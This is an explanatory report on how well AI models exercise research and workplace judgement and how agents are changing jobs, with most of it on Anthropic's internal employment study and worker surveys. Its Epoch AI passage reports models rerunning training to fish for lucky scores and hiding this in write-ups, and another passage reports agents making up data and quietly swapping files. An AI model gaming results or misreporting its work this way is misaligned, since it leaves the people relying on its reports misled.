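The strong claim holds only while AI stays worse at judgement than at execution, since human judgement would lose much of its value if agents could supply it cheaply. Researchers have tested AI's judgement mainly on AI research, because AI companies want to automate their own work and because it is usually clear whether a new training method improves a model. A decision about which method to try is therefore easier to assess than one about how a farming cooperative should measure productivity.

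AI researchers call this kind of judgement "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but tests only the last two.

### Choosing experiments

In the test, released in October, an AI model acts as the researcher on eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing the data to train a language model on and making a model resist hostile prompts. The researcher describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, writes and runs the program and reports the results, so a model can't make up for poor choices with good programming. The researcher then plans the next experiment. The model gets 40 hours on one GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models, and five days in all.

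Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks under the same limits and with the same coding agent, but the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, and each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the subject. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard, so a model that matched it would have done better than the other experts on that task.

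The best of the 20 models was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 2.3. If the expert reaches their best result at the end of the 40 GPU hours, a model that matches it after 20 hours scores 2, and a model that scores 2.3 matches it after a little over 17. The score depends only on the GPU hours needed to reach a given result. It doesn't measure how long the model or the expert spent thinking, or how much better the final result was.

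The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there were only eight tasks and a model's scores often differed enormously from one task to another. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than the score of any one model. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The best score doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

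The quality of the models' final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up. The two trends can differ because the last hours of a project usually add little, so a slightly better researcher may reach the expert's final result far sooner without improving on it much.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the final submissions by originality, and it found none in which the tested models had used a component missing from the published literature. The experts didn't invent any components in their 40 GPU hours either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts, and 8% changed one of the parts.

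The experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied from run to run, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to see whether the result held.

A company may be able to get more of this judgement by paying for a model to think longer. An older model, Opus 5.0, scored higher with each increase in the amount of reasoning. When it had to keep thinking while its experiments ran, it was 1.38 times as efficient as at its normal maximum and cost 53% more. There were so few tasks that chance could explain this last gain.

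### When nobody supplies the score

In the main test, researchers could ask for a score at any time, so somebody else had already decided what counted as a good result. Jaffe and Sherburn ran a second version of four of the tasks that withheld the score and only hinted at how they would mark the work. Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. The experts had been able to see their scores, so the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, and with only four tasks the drop could be chance. If it is real, it is not very large for a field where scores double every three months, because halving a score sets a model back by about three months.

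Other tests left more for the model to decide. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave two models 3,000 GPU hours each to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. A recent paper that neither model had seen had done this by having an AI learn from its own mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the gain in that paper on a generous reading, but 15% after adjusting for its method's much slower training. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement.

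This was a demanding standard because Epoch AI chose a paper that had succeeded. Many human researchers given the same brief and GPU hours would presumably have produced nothing as good, though nobody tested this.

The models' reporting is harder to excuse. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance made a useless method look better, and the transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model in training). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both also presented existing ideas as new. A manager who read only the report would have concluded that the project had worked.

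Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better, but none matched the paper. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild the method but gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is having them. But giving up too soon is arguably a failure of judgement, and execution and judgement are hard to separate in a project of this length.

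*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to decide even how to measure success. The researchers took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with six days, web access, $3,000 for AI use and further money for GPUs. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

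The agents did all the engineering without help, and the directions they proposed were close to those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Each gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished early, with more than half of its AI budget unspent.

The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers. In dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, without changing the research. This fits poorly with the idea that people will keep the job of checking while AI does the work, because the AI reviewers were fairly good at finding faults, while the agents failed at deciding what to do about them.

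Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Opus 4.8 is also unlikely to have been simply too weak a model, because it scored 0.84 in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, not far behind the best experts. It worked almost as efficiently as those experts when it had a score to aim at, but without one it stopped at work that experts rejected.

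Choosing which problem to work on is even harder to test, since nobody learns how the rejected ideas would have turned out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead compares models' choices with those of people. Experienced researchers chose between paired proposals for AI safety research, 92 pairs in all, then discussed their disagreements and revised their choices. Human researchers agree with the resulting preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time when it reasoned at length and 48% when it reasoned briefly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would turn out better.

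In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of the researchers distinguished taste in work that is easy to verify from taste in work that is hard to verify. The researcher wrote that models would be much stronger by now if learning to do well on one hard-to-verify test carried over easily to others.

### What AI companies still leave to people

AI companies have the best access to these models and a strong incentive to hand decisions to them, but so far they seem to have handed over few of the large ones. METR, which evaluates AI models, assessed the agents inside four leading companies and found no evidence that any company relied on them to set research agendas or make budget decisions, according to *rTaste* (2026), another test of research judgement. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute gives a similar account from late November, in which AI agents write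 and run code and carry out experiments, and in some projects AI systems also propose and test their own ideas, but people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. People can still set the priorities while AI does this.

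Keeping people in charge has not obviously slowed AI research. In a November report on Anthropic, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If scarce human judgement were about to limit this work, as the theory of the weakest step suggests it eventually should, some sign of it might be visible by now. But a few people setting the direction may be enough for a very large amount of AI research.

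### Tests in medicine, office work and games

Evidence from outside AI research is older, and most of it comes from models that newer ones have surpassed. In a 2025 test reviewed by Margondai and colleagues, a system built by researchers with ties to Microsoft correctly diagnosed between 80% and 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists who could not search for information or ask a colleague, so the gap is much larger than it would be in a hospital. Diagnosis is also closer to prediction than to judgement, since the patient either has the disease or doesn't. The test did not cover judgements such as whether a frail patient should go through treatment.

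Another test, OpenAI's GDPval, included more of the judgement that goes into ordinary office work. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compared AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. They rated the best 2025 model's work at least as good as the professional's in just under half of the tasks. That was about three times the rate of the previous year's models, and today's models probably do better still. But in each task a professional had already decided what to produce and written the brief.

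*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with 48 freelance professionals on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents were at least 88% faster and cost at least 90% less, but their work was worse. Some made up data when they got stuck, and some that couldn't read the user's file found a different file and carried on. A person in that position would normally stop and ask, a small judgement that matters a great deal to anyone who delegates work.

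More recently, six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, conclude that the models could "not yet" automate Epoch AI's jobs. They also report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The game tests a kind of judgement, since it consists almost entirely of choices with delayed consequences. But its rules are fixed, it is clear what counts as a win, and a player can start again after a loss.

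That is consistent with the tests in AI research. Models are already good, and improving quickly, at making judgements when somebody else has defined a measurable goal. They do worse when they must decide what counts as success, though the only test that varied this directly, Jaffe and Sherburn's, found that it made the work harder for them but did not make it impossible.

### Why people might decide even if AI judged as well

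Some reasons for leaving decisions with people don't depend on people being better at them.

One reason is that the goals belong to people. An agent could probably work out the cost of checking small differences in a ledger better than the accountant who chose the $100 cut-off. But how much an undetected error matters is up to the owners, and accounting skill can't settle it. An agent could ask them or infer the answer from their past choices, but it would still be working from their preferences. This reason is weaker where people have no preference until they see the options, because whoever presents the options shapes the goal. The analysts who adopted their agent's way of measuring farm productivity were in roughly that position.

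Someone must also answer for the result. A director who signs false accounts can lose her job, pay damages or go to prison. An agent faces none of these penalties, so the company, its insurers and the courts will want a person's name on the decision. But a signature preserves human judgement only if the person signing can tell when to refuse. Someone who approves forty entries without reading them takes the blame for the agent's decisions.

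People also have a right to make some decisions whether or not they make them well. A surgeon may know better than the patient whether an operation is worthwhile, but still needs the patient's consent. An election result is legitimate because voters chose it, even if a panel of experts would have chosen better. Similarly, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by machine.

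A person can also be useful as a second opinion without being the better judge, provided that she makes different mistakes. Suppose that AI makes the right call 95% of the time and a person 90% of the time, that there are only two options, and that their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 decisions the outcomes would be:

| Who is right | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Both | 855 |
| Only the AI | 95 |
| Only the person | 45 |
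| Neither | 5 |

If the company always follows the AI, it gets 50 decisions wrong. If the person overrules the AI whenever they disagree, that rises to 100. But if someone investigates the 140 disagreements and settles them correctly, the only errors left are the 5 where both were wrong. In practice, the person and the AI make the same errors more often than this, and the gain disappears if the person sees the AI's answer first and goes along with it.

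### How many people these reasons would keep in work

Even if all these reasons are sound, they may protect the role of a few decision-makers but not most jobs. People set goals and give consent mainly as owners, customers, patients and voters, and nobody pays them a salary for it. A patient's right to refuse an operation, for example, doesn't keep a radiologist in work. Most employees work towards goals that someone else has chosen.

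People in paid jobs are held accountable for work, but one person can answer for a great deal of it. Suppose a company has 40 accountants who each spend a fifth of their time on judgement, or eight full-time jobs in total. If AI came to judge as well as they do, and the company needed people only to set policy and sign the results, that might take 2% of the accountants' original hours, which is less than one full-time job, and the finance director probably signs the accounts already.

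Governments could limit the number of accounts or diagnoses that one person may sign for in a day, as they already limit the number of children that one nursery worker may look after. The number of people needed would then rise with the amount of work. This would also make the work more expensive, and firms and many of their customers would presumably oppose it.

The need for a second opinion could support more jobs than the other reasons, because it requires an expert on every decision, not just on policy. But a company could buy that opinion from another vendor's model for much less than a salary. The case for a person then depends on whether the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

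## Studies inside companies: how jobs change once agents are in daily use

An employer can see more of the working day through calendars, output figures and hiring records than a vendor can through its logs. In October, Anthropic used all three to study its own workforce.

### How Anthropic studied its own staff

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) combined interviews with 17 employees with employment records, logs of AI use, output counts for several jobs, staff surveys, calendars, message patterns on Slack and interviewers' scorecards for job candidates. They think Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the wider economy because it has reorganised its work so thoroughly around AI.

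박정환's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, points out that Anthropic published the study itself and released no raw data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The company also tripled in size within a year while its revenue rose steeply, which makes it hard to separate the effects of AI from those of growth.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) summarises a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, shortly before an expected stock market listing. But some of the findings, such as employees being unable to keep up with their agents, would make poor advertising.

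### Six agent hours for every employee hour

In March 2026, Anthropic's agents logged more hours than its employees for the first time. By August, the agents that employees ran interactively logged six hours for every employee hour across the company, and 19 for every employee hour in the research department.

For these figures, Wilmers and colleagues added up the time that agents, including any helper agents they started, spent generating text or using tools, leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. They assumed that employees worked 40 hours a week; at 50 hours, the ratio would be 4.8. 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, explains that three agents working for an hour count as three hours, and that six times the hours doesn't mean six times the output.

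*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. Delegation had grown a lot, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work to Claude. They mostly kept design decisions and anything that needed "taste" for themselves, though many expected this to change as models improved.

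### Five times as many commits

Engineers at Anthropic made 5.1 times as many commits each as they had in December 2025. Lawyers processed more contracts, salespeople closed more deals and the accounts department handled more invoices.

Some of this could come from the company's growth, so Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who had not yet. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions, and adjusted for lasting differences between people and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. The adopters' output rose soon after they started. But engineers chose when to start, and some may have started because they were about to begin a project that needed a lot of code.

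Wilmers and colleagues also checked quality by comparing code that the same person had written by hand and with an agent, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Engineers were no more likely to delete or reverse the agent's code within 90 days than the handwritten code. This is reassuring about obvious faults, but the measure misses faults that nobody noticed in that time.

The fivefold increase is harder to reconcile with the strong claim than it looks. In the worked example from economic theory, judgement took a fifth of a person's time. If Anthropic's engineers had also spent a fifth of their time on judgement in December, giving five times as many commits the same judgement each would fill their whole week, leaving no time to instruct agents, check their work or go to meetings. So either judgement took much less time to begin with, or agents make smaller commits, or each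 commit now gets less thought, and the number of commits doesn't show which.

### Waiting and reading

Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. Part of their evidence is that interactive agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The user may have spent those 12 minutes reading another agent's work, talking to a customer or having lunch. An idle agent also costs very little, unlike an idle employee. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A company that wanted people to think before replying might be happy with 80%.

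The figures on reading are more telling. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long people would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. They assumed that a token is three-quarters of a word and that people read 250 words a minute, so a million tokens would take 50 hours. Hochstein gives the results by department:

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
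|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who read for 20 hours a week would get through less than 5% of it.

Nobody needs to read everything an agent writes. Much of it is code, commands and intermediate results, and running a program is often a better check than reading it. But 250 words a minute is a pace for reading ordinary prose, and checking is slower. The accountant needed to read only one line carefully to catch the wrong $1,000 entry, but nothing in the output showed which line it was.

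In finance, then, people can't verify an agent's work by reading all of it, even if they do nothing else, so they have to choose what to check. Choosing well takes judgement because it depends on knowing where mistakes are likely and which ones would be expensive. Someone who doesn't know this can only sample at random or read the agent's own summary.

### Managing the agents

Employees responded by doing more of what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, the work of managing agents. It includes writing agents' standing instructions, planning jobs that several agents will share, having one agent review another, and building dashboards to monitor them. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. Its share was highest in the infrastructure teams, at 29%.

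The 22% figure is the share of employees' sessions that were about managing agents, although some press accounts, including Bot Mutiny's, report it as a share of their time. An AI classifier read 2,000 one-line summaries of chats and decided whether each was about the work itself or about managing agents. A session counts the same whether it lasts two minutes or all afternoon, and time spent reading or thinking without typing doesn't count at all, so the true share of time could be well above or below 22%. The increase is too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size, though, and classifier error could explain it only if the classifier had started labelling summaries differently.

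Some of the work resembles ordinary management. One engineer gave a team of agents a performance review to find out where their communication had gone wrong. Another had an AI assistant sort the requests that other agents were sending, because agents are poor at showing which requests are urgent. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared them to children who sound as alarmed when they need a juice box opened as when they have cut a finger. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) takes its title from an employee's description of the job.

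The change went deeper in at least one team, a product design team that used to write short pieces of text for Claude's website, such as the greeting that users see. This spring it built a system that let agents write the text, and then moved on to writing prompts and evaluations, which are tests of how well a model does something. Writing an evaluation means deciding what counts as good, so the team moved from execution to judgement, almost exactly the shift described in the strong claim. But its members already wrote for a living, and the company had closely related work for them.

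Moves like this have become more common at Anthropic, where employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month of 2026 than in 2025. However, quickly growing companies create many vacancies, and a shrinking one would have fewer openings for people to move into.

### More meetings

The median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Some of this could be because the company has grown and has been hiring more people in non-technical jobs, but technical staff who don't manage anyone also spend 16% more time in meetings. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that engineers now do more strategic work, and that people need to talk to settle questions of strategy.

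That explanation fits the strong claim and may be right. But a company that triples in size also needs more meetings to keep everyone informed, whatever tools it uses. Calendar data can't be used to check whether people decided anything in those meetings. Faster work could also lead to more meetings because teams whose agents change things quickly get in each other's way more often.

According to Hochstein, Anthropic has 17 engineers for every product manager, the person who usually decides what a team should build, and the ratio is rising. He had expected it to fall, since faster engineers should need more people to supply them with ideas. Perhaps engineers now often decide what to build themselves. If so, these decisions have moved to people who used to do more of the execution, which supports the strong claim, at least for Anthropic's current engineers.

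### Whom Anthropic hires

Junior staff fell from 27% of the company's new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% to 14% of all its technical staff. By June, about 6% of technical job postings were for juniors. In non-technical departments, juniors remained about a quarter of both hires and staff.

Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) stresses that these are shares of a growing total. If technical hiring tripled along with the company, 27 juniors among 100 hires would become 27 among 300, with experienced people taking all the additional jobs. A young applicant would still find it harder to get in if the number of applicants had grown too.

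Several details suggest AI caused at least part of the change. 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, by Tencent's technology news service, reports that discussion about needing fewer juniors started in January 2026 in core technical teams, including some of the heaviest users of Claude. Engineering and research teams gave junior hiring a lower priority from April. In a survey that month, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said AI had led them to hire fewer people. The number of juniors also grew more slowly in jobs where people used Claude for more complex work. Other causes are still possible, since a famous company that pays well may find it easier than before to attract experienced people.

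Wilmers and colleagues also used a classifier to analyse the scorecards of thousands of people hired since 2024. For technical jobs, interviewers increasingly mentioned autonomy and judgement and paid relatively less attention to expertise in a particular field. For non-technical jobs, they wrote more about understanding customers and believing in the company's mission, and less about execution. The share of assessments that mentioned skill with AI tools rose from about 5% to 15% for technical jobs and from about 7% to 28% for non-technical jobs.

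This is some of the most direct evidence that an employer wants judgement more than before, but the mentions could have risen because Anthropic now hires more senior people, even if interviewers looked for the same things in each kind of candidate. Interviewers would naturally write more about judgement when they interview senior candidates. Hochstein also doubts that the company has a separate interview for judgement, and guesses that interviewers still infer it from the usual coding and system design exercises.

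### When output doubles and the number of reviewers doesn't

Other companies run into the same limit on attention. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and reviewing them became the constraint.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but with twice as many changes, the same share means twice as many faulty ones. If 3 in every 100 used to go wrong, a team that went from 100 changes a month to 200 now has 6 failures to deal with. Whether that matters depends on how much damage a failure does. The reported doubling is also a little suspect because developers were ordered to double output, and those who know that their employer is counting pull requests can split one change into two.

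More code also doesn't mean that customers get proportionally more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate that commits rose by as much as 180% and releases by 30%, which implies that each release now takes more than twice as many commits as before. Downloads did not keep pace with the extra code either. Some of the extra commits may have improved the releases, but much of the added work seems not to reach users. Anthropic's fivefold rise in commits probably also led to a smaller rise in the software that reached users.

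The two studies don't show that the later steps consist of judgement. Between a commit and a release, people review and test the code, fix conflicts with other people's changes, get permission and wait for absent colleagues. A manager who wants faster releases might need reviewers with better judgement, or just more reviewers or better testing.

### Fifty-eight of Anthropic's customers

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on 66 interviews with people at 58 American companies that use Claude. According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), the companies include law firms, hedge funds, manufacturers, publishers and trucking companies, as well as start-ups built around AI.

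Companies adopted AI in three ways. In the first, top-down automation, management picks a process and automates it. The experts whose knowledge the automation needed often resisted, and employees worried, with some cause, about their jobs and about surveillance. AppSo's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, describes supervisors who used AI-generated reports on workload and error rates to ask employees, in real time, why they had slowed down.

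In bottom-up experimentation, employees use AI to build their own tools. A chemical plant's quality inspector, who had no programming experience, made a program to monitor filtration rates. Of about 100 such programs, 80% automated manual work, such as updating spreadsheets, and the rest replaced existing software. The programs also have to be maintained. The operations director of a large law firm dropped a plan to build a recruitment dashboard after working out how much its maintenance would cost.

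Experiments also give colleagues more to read. Interviewees spoke of "Claude grenades", long AI-written documents that keen users send to colleagues. One employee sent the IT team seven pages of instructions. Sending such a document takes seconds, but working out what it means takes perhaps a quarter of an hour, so the sender saves time partly by leaving the checking to someone else. A measure of the sender's productivity would not include that extra work.

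The third way is to reorganise the work around AI, which the researchers found was often part of the most valuable uses. Some companies gave one person a whole process. Others moved staff to the steps that AI had not sped up, including code review, judgement in sales and strategic decisions. This is the shift that the strong claim describes, but here managers had to arrange it, because handing out the software did not bring it about.

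#### Few layoffs and less hiring

Two-thirds of the companies in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) said they were hiring less because of AI. Only two described eliminating a position and dismissing the person in it. Most of the reduction came from companies that grew without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third from companies that didn't replace people who left. Ten companies hired more, mainly to introduce the AI tools. Nine cut back on outside contractors for work such as software, customer service and legal services, so some of the people who lost work were never on the companies' payrolls.

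Two of Neely's examples involve tasks that are supposed to stay with people. One company had clear approval rules, so an agent could take over much of the work of checking documents against them, and the company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Another decided it didn't need junior analysts, because executives could now query its databases themselves with AI. The executives already made the decisions and now took on the execution too, so no one moved from execution to judgement.

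AppSo reports that, of the uses with a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output, 19% cut its costs and only 7% directly benefited employees. Some workers hid the time they saved. One executive found that staff wouldn't admit how much AI helped because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week it saved them walking their dogs. Managers may therefore be wrong to believe that saved hours go to higher-level work.

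#### What one vendor's customers can show

The researchers chose the companies for variety and didn't try to represent the economy. Even if the 58 companies were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere between about 55% and 79%, not exactly two-thirds. Every company studied pays for Claude, so the sample leaves out firms that never tried AI or tried it and gave up. The share of all companies that hire less because of AI is therefore very probably lower than two-thirds.

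The scarcity of layoffs is more informative for the same reason. If AI had started to cause mass dismissals, they should have shown up among companies that use it heavily, though interviewees may have preferred not to tell a supplier about dismissals. The statements about hiring also have a weakness that anonymity doesn't remove, because they compare what happened with what managers think would have happened without AI. A manager who froze hiring because sales were weak may sincerely remember it as a decision about AI.

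### What supervising an agent involves

These company studies count sessions, hires and commits. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) instead observed 19 experienced developers at work. Each brought a task from a current project and spent about 40 minutes on it with their usual agent, thinking aloud. The developers then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agent.

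Park and colleagues started from Thomas Sheridan's framework for how people supervise automated systems such as autopilots and industrial robots. In it, the supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. Park and colleagues' version has seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix by hand, and update assets, meaning the reusable instructions that guide later work. Developers go through these stages in loops. For example, a developer who finds during review that the agent misunderstood something may go back to teaching it, or may fix a small fault by hand because that is quicker.

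"Wait" is new, and it matters because Anthropic's employees fill their waiting time by starting more agents. Park and colleagues may also have influenced the framework by showing the developers Sheridan's version before asking them to draw their own diagrams, though they told the developers they needn't follow it.

They then used the framework to study what other developers wrote on Reddit. Three demands came up across the stages. Developers have to keep the agent working towards what they actually meant, hold it to a higher standard than finishing the task, and keep understanding what it has done. To cope, developers put more of their effort into planning, hand parts of the supervision to other agents, and write down guidance they keep repeating.

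The first of these strategies concentrates judgement at the beginning, where it can prevent a wrong turn. The other two reduce how much supervision developers do by automating part of it. A second agent takes over verification by reviewing the first agent's work, and a written rule applies one decision to many later tasks.

#### More work for the same people

The time that agents save doesn't necessarily make the day shorter or calmer. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, Harvard Business Review, 2026) reports on an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 employees. Employees who used AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked across more hours of the day, often without being asked. People outside engineering started writing code, and engineers then spent time correcting and finishing it.

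This study covered one company, and interviews and observation can't show what its employees would have done without AI. But the pattern matches what people at Anthropic describe. One spoke of "eternal pressure" to move quickly and use Claude for everything, and another said that a break from managing agents usually means a meeting. As Bainbridge warned, people can't monitor well for long. Constantly switching between agents may therefore lead people who are capable of good judgement to judge worse.

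### How much of the new work is judgement

The weak claim looks true at Anthropic, where people spend more of their sessions managing agents. Engineers at other companies spend their effort on planning and review. It is harder to tell how much of this work is judgement.

Writing a specification for a team of agents clearly takes judgement, and so does writing an evaluation. Standing instructions require it only when someone writes or revises them. Reviewing is verification, which takes judgement when nobody has written down the standard, as with the accountant's $1,000 entry, but very little when the reviewer only compares a document with a list of rules. Watching a dashboard, answering an agent's routine question or sorting its requests by urgency is mostly monitoring. Wilmers and colleagues' 22% combines nearly all of these activities, so we can't tell from it which grew the most.

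I think monitoring and routine reviewing make up much of the new work and are the part least likely to last. They are tedious, they take up attention that companies are short of, and people already hand them to other agents wherever they can. An employee whose new job is mainly this work has moved from one task that agents can do to another. Decisions about goals and standards seem more likely to last, but the companies in these studies tend to give them to people who already have experience, by hiring senior staff, moving employees to the remaining bottlenecks or letting executives work without analysts.

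That leaves juniors with fewer ways to acquire the judgement that employers want. To address this, one law firm in Anthropic's November study has junior and senior lawyers go through AI-drafted documents together. In the trial with computer science students, reviewing an agent's work taught them less than doing the work, but they had no experienced colleague to explain what was wrong with it.

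## Surveys: how attitudes to agents differ by role

Companies tend to give the new work of directing agents to people who already have experience, so employees have different reasons to welcome or resent it. Surveys often report such differences by "role", which can mean occupation, rank or experience. When executives are keener on AI than their staff, any of these could be the reason, because executives are usually older, do different tasks and have more say over everyone's work.

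### What workers want to hand over

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. They took 844 computer tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves. One was a credit analyst's assessment of how risky a loan would be. Workers first talked about their jobs in a short recorded interview, then rated tasks from their own occupation that they knew well. Before each rating, they considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their job. The main question was, if an AI system could do the task completely, "how much do you want it to do it for you?" Answers ran from 1 ("not at all") through 3 ("moderately") to 5 ("entirely").

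The average answer was above 3 on 46.1% of the tasks. Workers who answered 3 or more could tick reasons. In 69% of cases they ticked that automation would free up time for high-value work, and in 47% that the task was repetitive. So those who want automation want it for roughly the reason given in the strong claim.

Only 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more for how much workers wanted to give them up, and 6% averaged 2 or less, so most were near the middle. People in the same occupation also disagreed a great deal about the same task. After Shao and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age, income and experience, the task itself explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in answers. With about eight ratings per task, chance alone would typically shift a task's average by 0.4 points, while the tasks themselves typically differ by less than 0.3. The survey is therefore better evidence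 that opinion is divided than of which tasks people want to give up.

Differences between whole sectors are more reliable because they average over many tasks. Workers in arts, design and media resisted most, favouring automation for only 17% of their tasks. Many were happy for AI to manage schedules and projects but not to create content. Across all occupations, people were less keen to automate tasks if they enjoyed them or worried about losing their jobs, but both links were fairly weak.

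A second question asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", and they answered on Shao and colleagues' Human Agency Scale. At H1 the AI does the task alone, at H3 person and AI are equal partners, and at H5 the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement. H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, and editors were the only occupation that mostly chose H5. The question is as much about what AI can do as about what workers want, so someone who had only seen a weak chatbot would have good reason to answer H4.

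The tasks that workers placed at H5 stood out mainly for involving communication with other people. Shao and colleagues also asked about uncertainty and high-stakes decisions, but these did not distinguish H5 tasks in the same way. Workers seem to expect that work with AI will require them more for dealing with people than for making decisions, which doesn't quite fit the strong claim.

### Where wishes and capability diverge

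Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI researchers and engineers which of the tasks AI agents could already automate. Combining the two sets of ratings divides the tasks into four groups:

| | AI largely capable in early 2025 | AI not yet capable |
|---|---|---|
| Workers fairly keen to automate | 43% | 13% |
| Workers less keen | 32% | 13% |

The cut-off for "keen" must be a little below an average of 3 here, since 56% of tasks are in the top row. What workers wanted was only weakly linked to what AI could do. AI has improved a great deal since then, so many tasks in the right-hand column have presumably moved to the left. If all of them had, AI could now do every task in the survey, including the 44% that workers were less keen to give up.

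Companies don't seem to be avoiding those tasks. Shao and colleagues used an AI model to match start-ups funded by Y Combinator, an American investor, to the tasks their products serve. Tasks that workers were less keen to automate made up 41% of the matches, close to the 44% expected if the start-ups chose tasks without regard to workers' wishes.

Workers' existing use of AI didn't match their wishes for automation either. The ten occupations that most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of Anthropic's chatbot in the winter of 2024–25. Some of these occupations may employ few people, and one chatbot's users aren't typical of all workers. But developers' heavy use of AI has shaped most of the usage records, so those records are a poor guide to what other occupations want.

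### Whether AI takes the drudgery

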